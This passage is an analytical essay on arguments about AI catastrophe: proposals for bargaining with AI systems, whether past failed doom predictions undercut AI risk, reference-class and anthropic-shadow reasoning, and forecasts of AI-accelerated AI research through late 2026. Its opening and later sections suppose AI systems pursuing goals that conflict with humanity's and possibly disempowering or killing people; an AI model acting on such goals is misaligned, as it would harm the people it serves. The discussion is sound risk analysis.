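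Goldstein suggests better tests of what AI systems can do, to reduce the disagreement about who would win, and a cap on how quickly their abilities grow, to make deals easier to trust. He also suggests designing AI systems to resemble people more closely. His last proposal is to let them take part in democratic institutions, because a group with no peaceful, legal way to pursue what it wants has less to lose by fighting. Many people who fear AI would regard this as surrender.

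The argument works best when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AI systems far more powerful than itself, and a superintelligence that could win with almost no losses would have little reason to bargain. Goldstein also assumes that the machines, like states, have goals that conflict with ours and act on them, and if they don't, we need only fear wars that people start.

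## What failed predictions of doom show about a new one

Sceptics who think the fear of AI has suspicious origins usually have a second complaint, that earlier fears of the same kind came to nothing. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have predicted doom many times, and every prediction has failed.
2. The claim that AI will destroy humanity is another such prediction.
3. Therefore it will probably fail too.

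This inductive argument extends a pattern from past cases to a new one. *Memetic Judo #1*, a guide to answering common objections to AI safety, accepts the argument as weak evidence, a rule of thumb for people who haven't yet looked at the evidence about the particular danger. Its strength depends on how many past cases there are and how closely they resemble AI.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The *New Republic* announced an age of famine in 1964, but obesity became widespread instead. Writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit predicted a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions, but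 COVID-19, by Lewis's count, killed 7 million in three years.

The last example is a poor example of an imaginary catastrophe. The pundit warned of a pandemic, and one arrived within about a year. The figure of seven million counts only the deaths that governments officially reported. The World Health Organization estimates nearly 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone, including deaths that official tallies missed and those that the disruption caused indirectly. By that estimate, the warning was too high by a factor of about two.

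Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he thinks posed a real existential risk during the Cold War, although no such war happened. So he accepts that a danger can be real even if the disaster never comes, which means that the absence of disaster in his other examples isn't enough to show that the people who warned were wrong.

### Sorting the record

The warnings people cite in this argument differ in what they predicted, who made them and why they failed. The table also includes some that came true, which sceptics tend to leave off their lists.

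| Warning | What it predicted | Extinction? | Expert backing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Miller, 1840s | Christ returns by October 1844 | No, the faithful are saved | None | Did not happen |
| Friedrich Engels, 1887 | A world war in which 8 to 10 million soldiers slaughter each other | No | Little | Came true |
| Public health scientists, 1925 | Leaded petrol poisons the public | No | Strong, though industry disputed it | Came true |
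| Stanley Baldwin, 1932 | Bombing wipes out European civilization in the next war | No | Strong | War came, civilization survived |
| Bertrand Russell, 1963 | Humanity probably dies out by 2000 | Yes | Divided | No nuclear war, several false alarms |
| Paul Ehrlich, 1968 | Mass starvation in the 1970s | No | Divided | Did not happen on that scale |
| Atmospheric chemists, 1974 | Industrial gases destroy the ozone layer | No | Strong | Began to come true, then averted |
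| Programmers, 1990s | Computers fail on January 1, 2000 (Y2K) | No | Strong | Largely averted |
| Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | A black hole swallows the Earth | Yes | Almost none | Did not happen |
| Epidemiologists, 2000s and 2010s | A new pandemic kills millions | No | Strong | Came true in 2020 |

Miller, a Baptist preacher in New York State, worked out his date from the Bible and persuaded tens of thousands of people. Most of the failed predictions in any long list are prophecies like his. Their failure is good evidence that scripture is a bad way to date the end of the world, but it is little evidence against forecasts made on other grounds.

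Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air power. Palladium compares this prediction with what happened. The Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies had fought with pikes and muskets. Aircraft, tanks and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Within about a decade, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more people than before the war. Baldwin was right that the war would come and that bombers would burn cities full of civilians, but badly wrong that it would end European civilization.

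Russell, a philosopher and mathematician who campaigned against nuclear weapons, put the odds at six to four on another world war in June 1952, according to the newspaper report *Prospects of Peace*. In October 1961 he told a rally in London that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year. That year ended in October 1962, the month of the Cuban Missile Crisis. When an interviewer reminded him of that forecast in Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963), he answered that the odds were "about three to one against survival" to the end of the century, which is a 75% chance of extinction.

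Russell had little basis for that number. In the same interview he called himself uninformed about the effects of a nuclear war. His minimum estimate of the deaths was half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe and Britain, which would have left most of humanity alive. But he also said that the most likely cause was a misunderstanding, such as a meteor on a radar screen, and the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983 was much like that. Humanity's survival is some evidence against Russell's figure. Survival was 25% likely if he was right and 90% likely if the true risk was 10%, so it favours the lower figure by 3.6 to 1. It favours a risk of zero over a risk of 10% by only about 1.1 to 1.

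Ehrlich, a biologist, predicted that famines would kill enormous numbers of people within a decade. Instead, harvests grew faster than the population, largely because farmers planted new high-yield wheat and rice. Plant breeders had started developing these crops long before his book came out, so his warning can't have done much to avert the famines.

### When people averted the disaster

Some predictions of disaster failed because people acted on them. Before 2000, programmers spent more than a decade correcting software that stored years as two digits, and Russia and the United States worked together to prevent glitches in their missile-warning systems. But the size of the danger is uncertain, because countries such as Italy started late, spent much less, and also had few problems.

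Will Petillo thinks this is the usual pattern for warnings that many relevant experts supported. In an informal tally he contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, he considers the Malthusian fear of overpopulation false, the ozone hole and nuclear war real but averted so far, and climate change probably catastrophic if nobody had done anything. That makes three real dangers out of four, but he compiled the list from memory, and none of the three clearly threatened to kill everyone.

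Any failed prophet can also claim that the disaster was averted, as Dorothy Martin did when her flood failed to arrive. The claim is much better supported for ozone because scientists measured the damage in 1985, governments restricted the gases by treaty in 1987, and the layer has begun to recover. Nuclear war offers no comparable test, and nobody can say how much deterrence, diplomacy or luck helped prevent it.

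If some warnings fail because people heed them, those failures are a bad reason to ignore the next one. They also differ from Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence. A treaty that stopped everyone from building one would leave that prediction untested.

### Scientists who checked their own work

Only two warnings in the table predicted extinction, and physicists overwhelmingly rejected one of them, the warning about the Large Hadron Collider. A man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider, and CERN, the laboratory that runs it, answered with detailed arguments that it was safe. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes other cases in which the researchers themselves investigated the danger, and these are closer to the situation in AI.

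During the Second World War, some of the physicists building the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would stop work if the chance was more than about three in a million. In that account, calculations put the chance slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work, later denied that there had ever been such a probability, saying ignition was impossible.

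In 1999 physicists assessed another particle collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and from this they calculated upper limits on the chance of disaster ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. A second team set an upper limit of 2 in 100 million and called the collider safe. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that even this limit, multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, meant an expected 120 deaths, and that nobody would allow an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

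Biologists had less evidence to judge by in the early 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared creating a deadly germ. They paused some experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California the next year, and let most of the work resume under strict rules, which they later relaxed. Paul Berg, who led the committee that asked for the pause, said in 2007 that they had overestimated the risks but had no data at the time to show it.

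AI resembles the biologists' problem more than the physicists', because researchers have no established theory from which to calculate the risk. Sceptics can fairly point out that the biologists' fears proved exaggerated. But Berg recalled that his committee had privately thought there was probably little or no risk, whereas many AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. There are very few past inventions, perhaps only nuclear weapons, that a large share of their own experts thought reasonably likely to kill everyone.

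### Examples without a count

The table can't provide a success rate for warnings because its rows were picked to show variety. Scott Alexander, the blogger who argued that AI safety is not a corporate plot, has made a similar complaint about sceptics' examples. He was responding to someone who argued that people had once feared coffee and that coffee turned out to be fine. Alexander replied that he could just as easily name dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. An example helps only if somebody has shown that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and as far as he knows nobody has. (Even the coffee example is doubtful. Kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and some of them did.)

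How a person found an example also matters. Suppose false alarms make up either 30% or 95% of all warnings. If you draw one warning at random and it is a false alarm, that favours the higher figure by 95 to 30, or about three to one. But you can find a false alarm under either figure if you go looking for one, so finding it that way isn't evidence for either. Alexander admits that his own side also looks for examples that suit its case. Stuart Russell, for instance, likes to recount that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That is a reason not to be absolutely certain that superintelligence is impossible, but few people are that certain.

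A proper count would have to define a warning, collect examples without knowing how they turned out, and include disasters that nobody predicted. In early 2025, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, made a more modest check of an investor's claim that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. She found Victorian doctors who thought rail travel could drive passengers insane and New Yorkers who were furious about overhead wires that had electrocuted people, but nobody who had expected either technology to wipe out humanity.

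She then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that met her standard. People instead sent her calls for regulation that look excessive in hindsight. One 2023 report had proposed strict controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, although companies had already released such models without disaster. She doesn't count this as a failed prediction because someone can want a precaution without expecting the disaster. Critics also mentioned OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay releasing its GPT-2 model, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse.

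Hastings-Woodhouse's method has obvious limits, most of which she acknowledges. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the post, many of her followers share her concerns, and she decided herself what counted. A more serious problem is that people who avoid giving dates can't have a dated prediction fail. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to say when superintelligence will arrive, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years can't fail before 2043. The lack of failures is therefore partly due to a lack of predictions that could have been tested by now. Hastings-Woodhouse does offer a test of her own side, which she thinks critics may fairly say cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists within ten years.

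### Choosing a reference class

Instead of counting predictions, one can count dangers. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a new case is compared in order to estimate its probability, and a base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class. Good forecasters often start from a base rate and then adjust it for what is unusual about the new case. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected reference classes for AI that outperforms people generally. Four of them give estimates of the chance of human extinction over 50 years:

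| Reference class | What it covers | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war and others | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
| Newly dominant species | Animals that died out after a more capable species arrived | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that might have seemed able to cause extinction | 3.9% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
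| Current AI systems | Serious AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0 to 0.10% |

The average for newly dominant species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats. Known threats are a suitable comparison for someone who regards AI as one more thing that people say could kill everyone. But Freitas-Groff thinks their average is too low for AI, because asteroids don't pursue goals and killing every last person by accident is hard.

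The species figure comes from adding numbers to the orangutan comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares use. About half of all species of large land animals vanished after humans reached them. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven caused no such extinctions as far as Freitas-Groff knows. If the relevant event is the arrival of a great ape, the average is 50% divided by 8, or 6.25%. If it is the arrival of any primate, of which there are about 450 species, the average is 0.11%. The same evidence therefore gives 50%, 6% or 0.1%, depending on which animals count as "relatively superintelligent".

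The current-AI figure deserves almost no weight. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and fewer than ten on a stricter reading. Extrapolating from those to 8 billion deaths gave the odd result that AI was more likely to kill everyone in a single year than all AI companies since 1982 combined. He attributed this to a fluke of the curve-fitting and urged great scepticism.

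He puts the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. An ordinary average of the classes, which the highest entries dominate, is about 4%, while a geometric average, which gives much more weight to very low entries, is about 0.03%. He also estimates that such AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources that people now hold. By these estimates, people are much more likely to lose a large share of their control than to die out.

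Critics call this "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's comparison with a different one. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise still shows which comparison someone needs to reach a given estimate of the risk. Almost none of his reference classes supports a chance of extinction above 50%, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that AI is unlike everything in them. But anyone who uses history to put the risk near zero has to explain why asteroids are a better comparison than the arrival of humans.

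### What a run of harmless inventions shows

The class of threatening inventions fits the sceptics' argument most closely, because they judge the next frightening technology by earlier ones, none of which has killed everyone. The observed rate of extinction is zero, but the risk from the next technology can't be estimated at zero on that basis, just as seven tails in a row don't prove that a coin has no head.

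Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method. He starts from a spread of beliefs about how dangerous a threatening invention is, called a prior, and updates it on $n$ inventions that did no such harm. With the prior he chose, the Jeffreys prior, the chance that the next invention causes extinction is

$$P = \frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

Seven harmless inventions give 0.5/8 = 6.25%, and eighty-one give 0.5/82 = 0.61%, almost exactly the ends of his range. Both counts can describe the same history, because the total depends on which inventions would have seemed threatening at the time and on whether, say, each new explosive counts separately.

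The prior matters as well. The Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on risks close to 0% and close to 100%. A uniform prior, which treats every level of risk as equally likely at the start, gives

$$P = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

For seven inventions that is 1/9, or 11%, nearly double the earlier answer. For eighty-one it is 1.2%. Both formulas give 50% when $n$ is zero, so using them means assuming that the first threatening invention in history had an even chance of killing everyone, which hardly anyone would have believed about gunpowder. For this reason, Freitas-Groff treats his figures as something like an upper bound.

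One can avoid choosing a prior by asking which levels of risk the record rules out. If each invention carried a 48% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving seven in a row would be 0.52 to the seventh power, or about 1%. Seven survivals therefore rule out, with reasonable confidence, only risks above about 48%. By the same standard, eighty-one survivals rule out risks above about 5.5%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would be hard to reconcile with the record if AI were simply the eighty-second invention of the same kind, but not if it were the eighth.

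*Memetic Judo #1* gives a reason to doubt that the inventions are of the same kind. It borrows the idea of technology's growing "blast radius" from Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company. A sword can kill more people than a club, an explosion in a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities. If that trend continues, some future technology will be able to reach everyone. This argument is also inductive, but it supports the opposite conclusion. It doesn't show that AI is that technology, but it does mean that a record of mostly weaker technologies will tend to understate the risk from stronger ones.

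### Nobody could have recorded an extinction

A long record of survival may also be misleading, because extinction would have left nobody to observe a different record. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Suppose that in 1945 someone thought it equally likely that nuclear weapons carried a 90% chance of extinction over the next 80 years or a 10% chance. Eighty years later, humanity is still here. The ordinary calculation lowers the probability of the high-risk hypothesis from 50% to

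$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.10$$

But anyone alive to do this calculation was bound to find that humanity had survived. If survival is certain on both hypotheses, given that somebody is there to ask, the calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.50$$

On this reasoning, 80 years of survival are no evidence about the risk. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies the same idea to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It argues that people who rely on the historical record will systematically underestimate how often such events wipe out observers.

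Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He points out that the second calculation takes for granted that somebody is alive, without counting that fact as evidence about the risk. Somebody is much more likely to be alive if the risk was low. Leaving this out is like ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

Thomas compares two studies of the Mediterranean diet. In one, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who follow it and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. That shows nothing about the diet, because the researcher would have found living centenarians however bad it was. In the other, the researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them live to 100, which is good evidence for the diet. Those who believe in the selection effect assume that humanity's situation is like the first study.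 Thomas argues that it is more like the second, since nobody searched through many planets for one that had survived.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety. She would have existed whatever happened here, so no selection effect applies to her, and she can treat our long survival as evidence that the risk was low. But a well-informed human knows the same facts about the Earth's history, and Thomas sees no reason why being human should change the conclusion.

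His main example, adapted from Ćirković and colleagues, is about supervolcanoes. In it, people survive an eruption only 10% of the time. If each generation has a one-in-two chance of an eruption, survivors will find eruptions in only about one in eleven past generations, because histories with many eruptions usually ended in extinction. The true rate is then 5.5 times the rate that survivors observe, so it seems they should multiply their estimates by about 5.5.

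Survivors' records can still be evidence of how rare eruptions are. Suppose people look back on eleven generations and find one eruption, which they survived. The probability of that record is proportional to $p(1-p)^{10}$, where $p$ is the chance of an eruption in each generation. For $p = 1/11$ this is about 0.035, and for $p = 1/2$ it is about 0.0005, so the record is some 70 times likelier if eruptions are as rare as they look. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption multiplies both numbers, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If there were an eruption every other generation, a record like this would mislead the survivors who had it, but hardly anyone would survive.

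*Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against adjusting the historical rate, though with extreme uncertainty. Thomas's answer assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome determines how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers dispute this, and nobody has settled how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Thomas's argument seems the better one, though, and on his view the first calculation about nuclear weapons was right.

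If so, humanity's long survival is strong evidence about natural dangers. In a model that Thomas reworks, surviving 200,000 years is about a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. That should reassure anyone worried about asteroids, but it offers almost no reassurance about AI, because there were no computers for nearly all of that time. The selection effect matters less here than either side tends to suppose, since even an unbiased record can't measure a danger that was absent during the period it covers.

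### Forecasts of lesser catastrophes

The record is more useful for disasters that most people survive, because these leave plenty of witnesses and selection effects hardly matter. A nuclear war, for example, would very probably leave survivors. If the risk of one had been extremely high since 1945, most people alive in the 2020s across all the ways history might have gone would remember a nuclear war. The fact that none has happened is some evidence that the risk was lower than Russell thought.

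The Black Death of the 1340s is probably the only global catastrophe, in the forecasters' sense, of the past thousand years. Counting even one such event makes the estimated chance of another depend less on the choice of prior. With $k$ catastrophes in $n$ centuries, the Jeffreys prior gives a chance of $(k+0.5)/(n+1)$ for the next century, which is 1.5/11, or about 14%. The uniform prior gives $(k+1)/(n+2)$, or about 17%. For seven harmless inventions, by contrast, one estimate was nearly twice the other. Antibiotics make another Black Death less likely and nuclear weapons make other disasters more likely, so 14% is only a starting point. But this history gives little support to the view that talk of mass death is always hysteria.

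The forecasts with short deadlines did worst. Miller gave a date, Russell a year and Ehrlich a decade. Several forecasters identified a real mechanism but overestimated how much it would destroy, as Baldwin did with bombing and Russell with false alarms. Someone who had dismissed all of their warnings would have been unprepared for the Blitz. For AI, this record is a reason to give more weight to a person's warning of serious harm than to the same person's warning of total destruction, and to be especially doubtful of a claim that everyone will be dead by 2030.

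Smaller disasters can also be evidence about larger ones. Small earthquakes and wars are far more common than huge ones, so a long quiet period is some evidence about the chance of a huge one. If AI disasters follow the same pattern, we should expect AI systems to kill hundreds or thousands of people before one can kill billions, and the absence of such events so far is mildly reassuring. Carlsmith expects roughly this kind of escalation. But if Soares is right that a system able to do enormous damage could almost certainly destroy humanity, the absence of smaller disasters is very weak evidence of safety.

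## How soon machines more capable than people could arrive

Forecasts about AI have a poor record too, with some predicting advances too early and others too late. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 no machine could tidy a room or hold a conversation. In 1958 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997.

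Recent forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that machines would need about ten more years to beat the best human players. One did so in 2016. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's score on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by mid-2022 and about 50% by 2025, but a model scored 50% in mid-2022.

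The same thing happened this year to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts). Its eighth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), ran from April 20 to May 11. Panellists estimated the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the best model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

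These errors are compatible because Simon's forecast covered all human work, whereas the forecasts that proved too slow each concerned a single game or test with checkable answers. AI could keep exceeding expectations on tests while still failing to do everything as soon as some people expect.

### The pace of progress at the end of 2026

The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is how long a person needs for the software tasks that a model completes about half the time. Understanding AI reports 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By these figures, the length doubled about every five months up to GPT-5 and about every three months after that.

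The apparent acceleration is uncertain, though. The true figure for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks left that the model could not solve. Only 19 of the tasks take a person longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time. If the true figure is 5 hours, progress did not speed up.

Other measures give better evidence of a faster pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked which best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, launched in March 2026, the best models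 scored under 1%. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

Mathematics has changed even more. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered $1 million each. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Both proofs are in a form that a computer can check, so nobody has to trust the companies' claims.

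Evidence about AI research itself has moved forecasters most. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying measurement, a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

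The result depends heavily on METR's choices of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the result to 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

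Outsiders also can't check most of the case, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". Critics also point out that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for access. But METR took no payment and its staff saw evidence the public didn't, so its conclusion deserves more weight than a claim by Anthropic alone.

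Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told securities regulators on November 10 that it had met this threshold. It based the statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the older models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

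### How AI could speed up its own development

AI research is a cycle. Someone has an idea, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on expensive chips, interprets the result and thinks of something better. AI has sped up the coding most, but this speeds up the whole cycle much less than one might expect. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it 12 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The work as a whole then goes faster by a factor of

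$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.85$$

Even if coding took no time, progress would only be twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues on similar grounds that producing enormously more code need not speed up progress by a similar amount, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model. To go much beyond a doubling, AI has to take over other parts of the cycle, above all "research taste", the judgment about which experiments are worth running.

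If it does, the improvements could feed on themselves. This is recursive self-improvement, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion in modern form. The effect on the wait can be large. Take an ability that would have needed eight more years of progress at the 2024–25 pace:

| Pace, compared with 2024–25 | Wait |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 years |
| 1.3 times as fast | 6.2 years |
| Twice as fast | 4 years |
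| 3 times as fast | 2.7 years |
| Twice as fast, and doubling again with every two years' worth of progress | 16 months |

In the last row, if $Y$ is the progress made so far, in years at the old pace, the wait is

$$\int_0^8 \frac{dY}{2 \cdot 2^{Y/2}} \approx 1.35 \text{ years}$$

METR's evidence is mostly about the middle rows. Whether the last row is realistic depends on whether researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Suppose the number of chips stays fixed. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before. If it less than doubles it, the gains from automation gradually fade. Nobody has measured this well enough to say which will happen in the coming years.

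Several things could stop the feedback even if AI becomes a brilliant researcher. A thousand brilliant researchers with enough chips for ten experiments can still run only ten experiments, and a large training run takes weeks or months however clever its designers are. More chips require factories, power stations and people to build them. Useful training data may run short, especially in subjects where computers can't mark the answers. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it isn't confident. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can examine this part of the argument least.

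People still do the most important work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Dario Amodei wrote on November 30 that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The newsletter complains that nobody outside Anthropic can verify any of this. A six-week delay makes little difference to any forecast below, though a long pause by the whole industry would matter.

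### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its members first moved their forecasts later, then earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts had barely changed by August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They changed sharply on November 10, after METR's report came out.

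Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new forecasts for two events. The first is the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. The second is the arrival of AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. The forecasters put the chance of this happening before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

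LEAP asked its panellists to forecast a different event, the point at which most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

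| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

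News stories could easily turn the third row into "experts expect AGI by 2050", which is slightly wrong. The year 2050 applies only if the event happens this century, so the implied chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. On the same reasoning, the chance by 2039 is about 20%, since the median expert gave that year a 25% chance on the same condition. (Combining medians like this is only approximate.)

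The AI Futures Project expects machines to beat top experts at virtually everything decades before LEAP's panellists expect them to beat a very good professional at most tasks. The first is harder, so the difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap. Some of it may come from the dates of the forecasts. LEAP's panellists answered six months before METR's report, and in August even Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030. The panellists may expect the event sooner now, but probably not twenty years sooner. Most of the disagreement seems to be about whether AI research will produce systems that speed up further AI research.

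The November forecast also has weaknesses. Lifland and colleagues published it in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their several methods gave results from early 2027 to mid-2028, but the methods share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Their model had also just failed a test. They interpret METR's findings to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, but three months earlier the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% in even Kokotajlo's version of the model.

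A surprise that large should lead a forecaster to doubt the measurement as well as the model. Suppose someone had given a 4% chance to such an acceleration, and thinks a study like METR's would always detect a real one but would wrongly report one 10% of the time. After reading the report, that person should believe in the acceleration with a probability of

$$\frac{0.04}{0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.1} \approx 0.29$$

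Someone who had started at 20% would end at about 71%. How much the report should change a reader's estimate therefore depends heavily on where that estimate started. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that the companies' earlier statements should already have persuaded people, and that some people are now overreacting. He thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

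### Why the wait could be longer

The sceptics Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that people and organisations will set the pace at which AI changes society. For example, a machine might design a hundred promising drugs in an afternoon, but each drug would still need clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made the argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

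This argument is mainly about AI's effects, so someone could accept all of it and still expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. An AI company needs no regulator's permission to let a model redesign its training code. But the three also question the forecasts of rapid self-improvement directly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. AI would have to take over judging which research questions are worth asking for its progress to become self-accelerating.

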